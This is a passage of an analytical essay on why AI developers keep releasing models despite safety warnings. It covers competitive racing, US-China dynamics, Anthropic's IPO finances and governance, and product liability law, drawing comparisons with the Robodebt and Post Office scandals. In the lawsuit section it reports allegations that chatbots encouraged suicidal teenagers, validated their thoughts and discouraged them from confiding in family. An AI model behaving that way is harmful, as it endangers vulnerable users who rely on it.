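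In the model, a developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that slows every developer, because its rivals slow only part of the way. If a rule covered only safety research, and required every developer to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on it instead of the assumed 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. That is a real improvement, but a small one next to the effect of slowing every developer.

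Gan applied this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit speed, so in Gan's model the race stays as fast as before. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding".

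Rivals also have to want the rule when it would help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose AI may move ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold. When the firms are level, both pause if they are only a little past the threshold, but both race if they are well beyond it. In this model, each further step past the threshold adds less danger than the last, so a firm already far past it has less to gain by stopping. If this is right, companies that wait for clear proof of danger before agreeing to slow down may no longer want to slow down once they have it.

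### China and the White House

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Supporters of racing argue that if the United States slows down, China will build the most powerful systems first and gain a lasting military and economic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this argument, which it describes as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

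Another set of invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose each country gets 3 if both go slowly and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country then does better by racing, whether its rival goes slowly (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). Now suppose that any race, even by one country alone, has a 40 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to both. Racing against a slow rival is then worth only 2.4, so going slowly is better. Against a racing rival, racing is worth 1.2 and going slowly 0.6, so racing is still better. Each country now does best by matching the other, so the problem is mistrust rather than greed. A way for each country to verify that the other is going slowly could solve it.

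In this example, the dilemma disappears once the risk exceeds 25 per cent, because 4 × 0.75 is 3. People who put the risk at 5 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent can therefore agree about China's intentions but disagree about racing. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, which gives a country a self-interested reason to hold back.

Competition with China also justifies less haste than people who cite it often suppose. If American developers were eight months ahead of Chinese ones, they could together spend up to eight months on safety work without losing first place. No company could do so alone, because another American company would overtake it. In that case, domestic competition uses up the lead, and the US government could regulate that competition without China's agreement.

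Washington has shown little interest in limiting the pace of AI development. Trump has opposed broad restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, and in September 2026 CBS News reported his remark that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". A company that wants a legal limit on every developer's pace must therefore seek it from a president who opposes one, though the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections may bring more scrutiny from Congress.

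The government has also pressured a company for refusing particular uses of its models. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense demanded to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued in March.

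A government that is also a large customer can thus make refusal expensive, and its threat is more credible when a rival is ready to take the contract. Anthropic nevertheless held to its refusal and was willing to lose government business over two specific uses. It was not willing to promise that it would fall behind its competitors, however, and its weaker pledge on pausing took effect the same week.

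### Clients who could not leave

The public bodies described earlier had no rivals that could take their clients. If Australia's Department of Human Services had suspended Robodebt for six months in 2017 to check its legality, it would still have had the same welfare recipients and files afterwards. The government would have collected any genuine debts later, at some cost to that year's budget. If an AI company waits six months, its customers may rebuild their software around a competitor's model. Competition therefore gives AI companies a reason not to stop that the agencies did not have, because a delay may lose them gains that an agency would mostly just receive later.

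The lack of competitors also removed a check on these agencies. A student with a false debt could not take her benefit claim to another welfare department, and Dutch parents could not choose another tax authority, so their complaints cost the agencies no revenue. AI suppliers, however, know that a large business that distrusts them can leave within months.

Organisations can rush even without competitors. The Australian government rushed Robodebt through cabinet to meet a budget timetable. A company that blames its competitors for a short testing period may be right about the pressure, but some of the haste could come from its own plans.

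### Race talk as an excuse

A company gains something from launching even if it has no competitors. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist will be too eager to launch if the total harm from an unsafe product, divided by the part the firm pays for, exceeds 1 plus the customers' benefit per unit of profit. Suppose an unsafe launch would cost society 20, of which the firm would pay 2.5, and customers gain 2 for each 1 of profit. The ratio of harms is 8, which exceeds the threshold of 3, so the firm will accept risks that society should refuse.

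Gan tried to measure how much of the excess danger in his model comes from the contest for the prize, and how much from each developer's disregard for the harm its speed does to the others. The split depends on which cause he removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, but only 44 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent.

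OpenAI published *An Alien Mind* three days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. On the same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own. Critics can reasonably call this hypocrisy, but a company would also act this way if it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down and thought that slowing alone would be useless. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote the Chicago model, told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company can therefore be sincere in calling for regulation that also benefits its business.

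Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from decisions that the race barely affects. Publishing staff objections after a launch, or giving evaluators access to internal records, would barely reduce a company's lead, so a company that refuses to do these things and cites its rivals is probably making an excuse. A company that says it would pause if it were far enough ahead could state in advance how many months' lead would be enough, and who outside the company would measure it. If it later gained that lead and didn't pause, outsiders would have clear evidence that competition wasn't its reason for continuing.

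## Investors, revenue and spending commitments

An AI developer would lose money by delaying a model even if it had no rivals. It orders chips and data-centre capacity long before it knows how good the next model will be or who will buy it, and it owes most of that money whether or not it releases the model. These commitments raise S, the cost of stopping, and so do the expectations of investors, who have already paid for future growth.

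The fullest figures come from Anthropic. On 26 October 2026 it filed a registration statement, which an American company must publish before offering shares to the public, and it updated the accounts on 2 and 10 November.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, of which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion to an accounting charge. The charge, which used no cash, arose because Anthropic had borrowed through notes that lenders can convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable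 as the company did. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

By 10 November Anthropic had committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027, and that some payments run to 2045.

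Other press totals are much lower, mostly because they count different things. The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, covers only cloud computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) also includes chip leases. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) totals every deal named in the October filing, including some with no fixed price.

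| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of them non-cancellable | Wall Street Journal, in thezvi |
| At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential draft | Reuters, in IBTimes UK |
| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases | Kahn |
| $782–807 billion | All the deals named in the October filing, at their minimum, maximum or estimated value | Tom's Hardware |
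| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total on 2 November | The Standard |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total on 10 November | Observer |

The largest item missing from the cloud figure is about $161 billion in rent for chips leased through Broadcom. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion also leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed amounts. Tom's Hardware included deals of this kind. Without them, its sum drops to about $637 billion, so the official total must contain roughly $250 billion in interest, newer contracts or deals that the October filing did not describe. The filing also says that about $447.5 billion of the commitments will fall before the end of 2030, which is a different sum from the $450 billion of cloud agreements.

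Anthropic can end some of these contracts more easily than others. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it doesn't use the chips, unless the supplier seriously breaches the contract. But from early 2027 it can end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. It would pay about $9 billion during the notice period, at about $3.1 billion a month.

Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and can cut their usage or leave at short notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business. In the filing, Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, Kahn reports. It usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so by the time a tester reports a flaw in a new model, the company has probably already contracted for the chips that will run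 it.

### What a three-month delay might cost

Suppose Anthropic holds back its next major model for three months because of a warning. The cost can be estimated from its accounts with four assumptions:

- Without the delay, revenue for the quarter would equal the third quarter's $16.96 billion.
- The new model would bring in 40 per cent of that. More than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the example supposes that half of this came from models in their first three months.
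- Customers would spend half of that money on Anthropic's older models and half with its competitors.
- Anthropic would pay suppliers a quarter of the $70.7 billion due in the year, with or without the delay, and would save nothing on other costs.

The delay costs Anthropic $3.4 billion of the $6.8 billion that the new model would have brought in. Revenue falls to $13.6 billion while payments to suppliers stay at $17.7 billion, so the shortfall before salaries grows from $0.7 billion to $4.1 billion.

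The delay costs $3.4 billion. This excludes the $17.7 billion that Anthropic owes with or without the delay. The contracts matter because they prevent the company from cutting its costs when revenue drops, as it could if it rented chips by the day.

The weakest assumption is that half the money goes elsewhere. The delay could cost anything from nothing, if customers spent all of that money on older models, to $6.8 billion, if they spent none of it on them. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could use capacity reserved for the new model to sell more of the old ones, which would make $3.4 billion too high. But the example also ignores growth and customers who never come back. If Anthropic permanently lost 5 per cent of its revenue, it would lose a further $3.4 billion every year at the third quarter's rate.

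Pausing a training run has different effects from postponing a launch. Anthropic uses one pool of chips for everything, and Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic paused training, it could therefore use the freed chips to sell capacity to customers who are waiting for it. A pause might raise revenue for a few months, until the lack of a newer model began to hurt sales.

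Some of Anthropic's financing becomes more expensive if its revenue falls short. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), citing a report in Fortune, describes an agreement that lets Anthropic cover lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom. The interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

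### The flotation and the fall below $83

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, and raised a record $93.5 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day 17 per cent above the offer price. By 24 November the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

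Investors who pay 40 times sales for a company expect it to grow. If a delayed model led them to value Anthropic 5 per cent lower (an invented figure), its shareholders would lose $75 billion on paper, about 22 times the revenue lost in the example above. Anthropic would not have to pay out that money, but its founders, staff and early backers would hold less valuable shares, and the company would raise less money from any new shares it sold.

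On 24 November the shares fell 6.5 per cent to $81.91, their first close below the offer price, Hindustan Times reported. A report that AI company staff thought unreleased models unsafe came out the same day, but about four-fifths of the drop from the opening price had happened by the previous evening, when the shares stood at about $87.60.

Investors had plenty of other reasons to sell. A wider selloff in technology shares had pulled down the main American indexes the week before, and the Nasdaq fell 1.5 per cent on the day itself. Investors were worried about higher interest rates and about cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some analysts thought that Anthropic had sold too many shares at too high a price. Its underwriters had also used up an option that might have helped them support the price. Insiders could sell part of their holdings from the first day, and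 Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold shares worth more than $280 million. They sold only about 1.4 per cent of what each held, and they sold to the underwriters, so the sales probably affected investors' mood more than the supply of shares.

To isolate the effect of the safety report, an analyst would normally estimate how much Anthropic's shares tend to move with the market and subtract that from the day's fall. The shares had been trading for only four days, too short a history for such an estimate. Even if the report had clearly caused the fall, investors' reasons for selling would be uncertain. Some might have feared accidents and lawsuits, and others that a developer would delay its models. Managers would have reason to be more careful if the first fear were stronger, and to ship if the second were. Determining which is stronger would require many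 such reports at several listed companies.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warned investors in the filing that its caution might cost them money. Its precautions might let less constrained rivals improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company also warned it might delay or abandon opportunities to serve its public purpose. People who bought shares after reading these warnings will find it hard to complain that a delay surprised them, which gives managers some freedom to stop.

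Other passages suggest the opposite. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic still won't slow down on its own, and it says it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

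### Structures meant to hold investors off

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must by law balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Delaware law lets directors decide how to balance these interests. Only shareholders, not people harmed by a model, can sue over those decisions. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The law therefore gives directors much the same protection whether they delay a model on safety grounds or ship it.

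A second safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found no such share in the first draft of the filing. It adds that the share has no expiry date and that, if the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's.

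An investment fund that bought a fifth of Anthropic's ordinary shares and demanded faster releases could still be outvoted on everything. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run, but that counts in favour of the voting structure for anyone worried about pressure from investors.

The Trust is much weaker against the founders. Mowshowitz concludes that they can overrule it if employees join them. Employees vote on such matters through their own shares, which are allocated almost entirely according to how much stock they have pledged to charity. Before the flotation, the Trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of those four seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break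 a tie. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a launch and the other three, including Amodei, had backed it, he would have decided. The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check how its backers might dissolve it.

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled it since a restructuring in October 2025. The Foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares at that point and can appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt a release. But almost the same people sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The company has filed confidentially to sell shares and hopes to list in 2027, after which the Foundation would also have to resist pressure from outside shareholders.

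In November 2023 the directors of the charity that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, and no shareholder could outvote them, but they could not run the company without its staff.

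### Staff who own shares

Those employees may have acted mainly out of loyalty or dismay at a decision the board barely explained. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

Anthropic's staff also have a lot to lose if the share price falls. Hindustan Times reported that the company had 1.77 billion share options outstanding before the flotation and had set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new staff plan. A $1 change in the share price changes the value of the shares under those options by $1.77 billion. The founders each have even more at stake. Dario Amodei's votes protect him from other shareholders, but his wealth still depends on the share price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists his holding at 245 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the close on 24 November.

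Owning shares gives a safety researcher a reason to keep quiet, or at least to wait. Some of the dates on which Anthropic's insiders may sell depend on its earnings announcements, so a public warning just before one of those dates could cost the researcher's colleagues a lot of money. Robodebt's compliance officers risked their careers by objecting, but not their savings. A listing probably also produces engineers who have sold enough shares to live on and can afford to resign in protest, which few welfare officials could.

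### A treasury's loss and a company's

Long computing contracts, like Robodebt's savings target, commit money before anyone has shown that the product works. The Australian treasury could absorb Robodebt's loss, but Anthropic can't raise taxes to cover one. Its commitments from the second year to the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year, roughly 70 per cent more than its annualised third-quarter revenue. Revenue grew 47 per cent in that quarter, so it may well reach that figure, but a long stagnation could ruin the company.

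Anthropic could afford to wait three months, though the delay might still lose it customers or lower its share price. The company had $132 billion before the flotation, and Observer reported an early estimate that it would receive $84.6 billion more from the share sale and a private placement. The $4.1 billion gap in the example is about 2 per cent of the total.

The suppliers might also be lenient. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent it computers and resell its models, so they would have good reason to renegotiate rather than let it fail. That gives Anthropic a mild version of the soft budget constraint that protects a state agency. But they would probably want something in return, and suppliers that earn money from Claude's growth are unlikely to ask for slower releases.

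Selling shares to the public also makes hiding a warning riskier. Under American securities law, buyers can sue a company whose registration statement misstates or omits a material fact, without proving that it meant to deceive them. General warnings don't always satisfy the law. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, over reports that described security failures as only a possibility after Google had found one. When the Post Office had its problems with Horizon removed from the Royal Mail prospectus, the people who knew the facts didn't work for the company selling shares. At an AI developer they do, which raises both d and L for whoever conceals a known flaw.

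The law requires Anthropic to tell investors about a danger, but not to remove it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing counts harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He also notes the filing's warning that the company's statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A cautious lawyer might therefore advise staff to write less about those risks.

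## Liability and who pays for the harm

People who lose money or health because of a flawed system can sue the organisation that ran it. If those deciding whether to stop the system expect such claims and expect to be affected by the cost, L rises in the rule V + S > p × d × L. The Australian, British and Dutch governments have all paid large sums for their failures, but the money came from taxpayers, so the officials who ignored the warnings had little to fear from the payments.

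### What Robodebt's victims could claim

The simplest claim for a person who had paid a false Robodebt was for a refund. Courts can order one when somebody has taken money without a legal basis, whether or not the taker knew it. A refund covers only the money taken and perhaps some interest. A negligence claim can add compensation for distress or lost earnings. But the claimant must first show that the government owed her a duty of care, and Australian courts are reluctant to impose one on a public body administering a statute.

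She could also allege misfeasance in public office, a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. Justice Jonathan Beach set out the requirements in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). A public officer must have exceeded his powers while purporting to do his duty. He must have known he was acting unlawfully, or been recklessly indifferent to whether he was. He must also have foreseen the likely harm or been reckless about it. The claimant must also prove that his conduct caused her loss.

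The class action began without a misfeasance claim, and the parties first settled it in November 2020. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) called this an A$1.2 billion settlement, but most of that sum consisted of refunds the government had already promised and debts it agreed to drop. The new money was A$112 million, including legal costs, and the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes it as interest. After A$8.4 million for the lawyers, this left about A$270 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in June 2021, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

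The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents gave the lawyers grounds to allege that officials had known or had not cared. Two members of the class applied to appeal against the old settlement in September 2024, and the Commonwealth agreed to a new one after mediation in July 2025. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The Commonwealth will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million, and SBS calls this the biggest class action settlement in Australia's history.

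About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of this, an average of roughly $3,500 each after a litigation funder takes its commission. Claimants who repaid a false debt can accept $1,750 without evidence of further loss, and those who prove that the debt caused a psychiatric illness can claim up to $50,000 for it. The new settlement also covers people who became ill after a relative died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, more than 13 years after cabinet approved the scheme.

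Evidence of what officials knew therefore helped produce a second settlement almost five times the size of the first. The second settlement was also larger because it covered more people and a different party was in government. But the unlawful debts were the same in both, and Beach said the documents were the foundation for the new claim.

That claim accused five senior officials and no minister. The claimants argued that the Commonwealth was liable as the officials' employer, and only the Commonwealth will pay. The Deniliquin Pastoral Times puts the government's total cost at more than $2.4 billion. The two settlements and the $1.763 billion of debts that the government unlawfully asserted add up to almost the same figure, so most of the total is probably money that nobody owed. The settlements themselves cost about $24 per Australian resident.

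### Who paid in the Netherlands and Britain

In December 2020 the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wronged, without requiring proof of a loss that large. It later recognised roughly 40,000 such parents, so the minimum payments alone come to about €1.2 billion. It also cancelled debts and compensated some parents for larger losses. Its estimate of the total cost rose from about €500 million in early 2020 to more than €5 billion two years later. The Dutch data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022 for misusing personal data, but these fines moved money within the state.

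The Post Office's £58 million settlement in 2019 left only about £12 million for the 555 claimants after their lawyers and funders were paid. That was about £20,000 each, less than many had lost. The British government has since funded much larger schemes, which have paid some 14,000 people an average of about £120,000 each. Fujitsu said in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, but the Treasury cannot sue to enforce a moral obligation.

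The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that we should not expect damages to deter a government as they deter a firm. A firm that pays damages loses profit, while politicians respond to votes and may lose none over a bill spread across millions of taxpayers. The three affairs fit his argument fairly well. Court cases ended Robodebt and exposed the Post Office, but they did so through rulings and evidence rather than the threat of damages. There is little sign that anyone in 2016 considered what compensation might cost in 2026.

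### Whether a chatbot is a product

AI developers pay damages from their own money. In the United States, an injured person usually sues for negligence, product liability or both. To prove negligence, she must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, she must show that a defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A maker may also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew of or could have discovered.

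Product liability has traditionally covered tangible goods, not services, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, and a chatbot is software that produces text. Companies can also invoke constitutional speech protections and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content. Plaintiffs therefore challenge the chatbot's design. According to Mondaq, they argue that Section 230 does not cover a human-like personality, persistent memory or features that prolong use.

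Garcia v. Character Technologies was the first important test. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him. She also sued Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and rehired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a similar chatbot ruling, in which the alleged design faults included the default settings and a lack of safeguards.

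eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* took this to establish that chatbot apps can be products in law. That is too strong. The judge had decided only that the case could continue if Garcia's allegations were true, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The companies settled in January 2026 along with several similar cases, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability, as Fortune (2026) reported. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement spared the companies a trial, and it also spared them an appeal ruling that other plaintiffs could have used.

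### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* include strict product liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that, in the strict liability claim, the parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility and blames any harm on Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product.

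The Raines also sued Sam Altman personally, along with unnamed employees and investors. They may not win against him, and companies usually pay their executives' legal costs. But he became a defendant within months of the death, whereas the Robodebt class action was against the Commonwealth alone.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated Raine with other cases in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so that one judge could handle the questions they share. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve cases in the original order. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, by which time Microsoft was also a defendant. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs,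 announced three more lawsuits that it expected to join the group. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge has refused to pause a separate case over two deaths.

Similar claims against social media companies are further along, with mixed results. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, and Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) mentions another verdict that month in New Mexico. But a federal court in New York dismissed claims based on addiction because that state's product liability law requires a physical injury, according to defence lawyers writing on Mondaq, who play up the ruling. A chatbot user's death would meet that requirement, but a delusion lasting three months may not.

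Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, accusing it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of recklessly pursuing profit. They want civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

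*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta, but that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users, and in August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The new version may be a response to the lawsuits, although parents and legislators were demanding the same thing.

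### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. American judges are still working out whether software is one. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so older models remain under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies them. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

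Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts can consider whether it can keep learning after sale. A developer that still controls a model through updates can be liable for defects that appear later. The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, and it sets no upper limit on total liability.

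It also addresses the difficulty of proving a claim about a system that only its maker understands. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, possibly including its test reports. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Such a rule would have greatly helped a postmaster with an unexplained shortfall in 2003.

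A company can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. A developer whose testers reported the flaw before release could hardly use this defence. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or compensate businesses. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

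### What regulators can take

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its level in the third quarter of 2026 for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, less than the $3.4 billion that a three-month delay might cost the company on the assumptions used earlier. On purely financial grounds, shipping would therefore be the better choice even if the fine were certain. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market, which would probably worry managers more.

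An official at the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include false claims about safety. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on such practices. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. An investigation can still be costly, because the commission can demand internal documents that private plaintiffs may later request.

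### What a warning does in court

A written warning can prove that a company knew of a danger. This helps a plaintiff show negligence, because a reasonable company takes more care over a risk it knows about, and it can raise the damages. In California, a jury can add punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. To win punitive damages from a company for an employee's conduct, the plaintiff must generally show that an officer, director or senior manager took part in it, approved it or knew about it.

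OpenAI's and Anthropic's release policies send test results to senior executives, which creates the kind of record a plaintiff needs. An executive who approves a release despite an unresolved warning on file exposes the company to more liability than one who never saw the warning. This gives executives a good reason to deal with warnings, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer that less be written down.

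Liability can give a company a financial reason to discourage written warnings. Suppose a flaw has a 20 per cent chance of injuring someone and would cost $12 million to fix. If nobody has written a warning, the injured person has a 50 per cent chance of winning $50 million, so the company's expected liability is 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = $5 million. If the company has ignored a written warning, the chance of winning rises to 80 per cent and the award to $150 million, so the expected liability is $24 million. The company would therefore fix the flaw if it had a written warning, but it would expect to save $7 million by discouraging the warning and leaving the flaw in place.

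The law limits this advantage. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and the duty to warn covers dangers that competent testing would have revealed. If juries punished a company as severely for failing to look for a flaw as for failing to act on one it had found, the award for not looking would also be $150 million and the expected liability $15 million, so it would be cheaper to look for the flaw and fix it.

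Juries, however, may punish a company for weighing safety against cost. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi described giving several hundred people eligible for jury service invented cases about car makers. Participants tended to punish a company more severely if it had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the lives it would save. The cases lacked the arguments of a real trial, but even inconclusive evidence can be enough for lawyers to advise a client to put less in writing.

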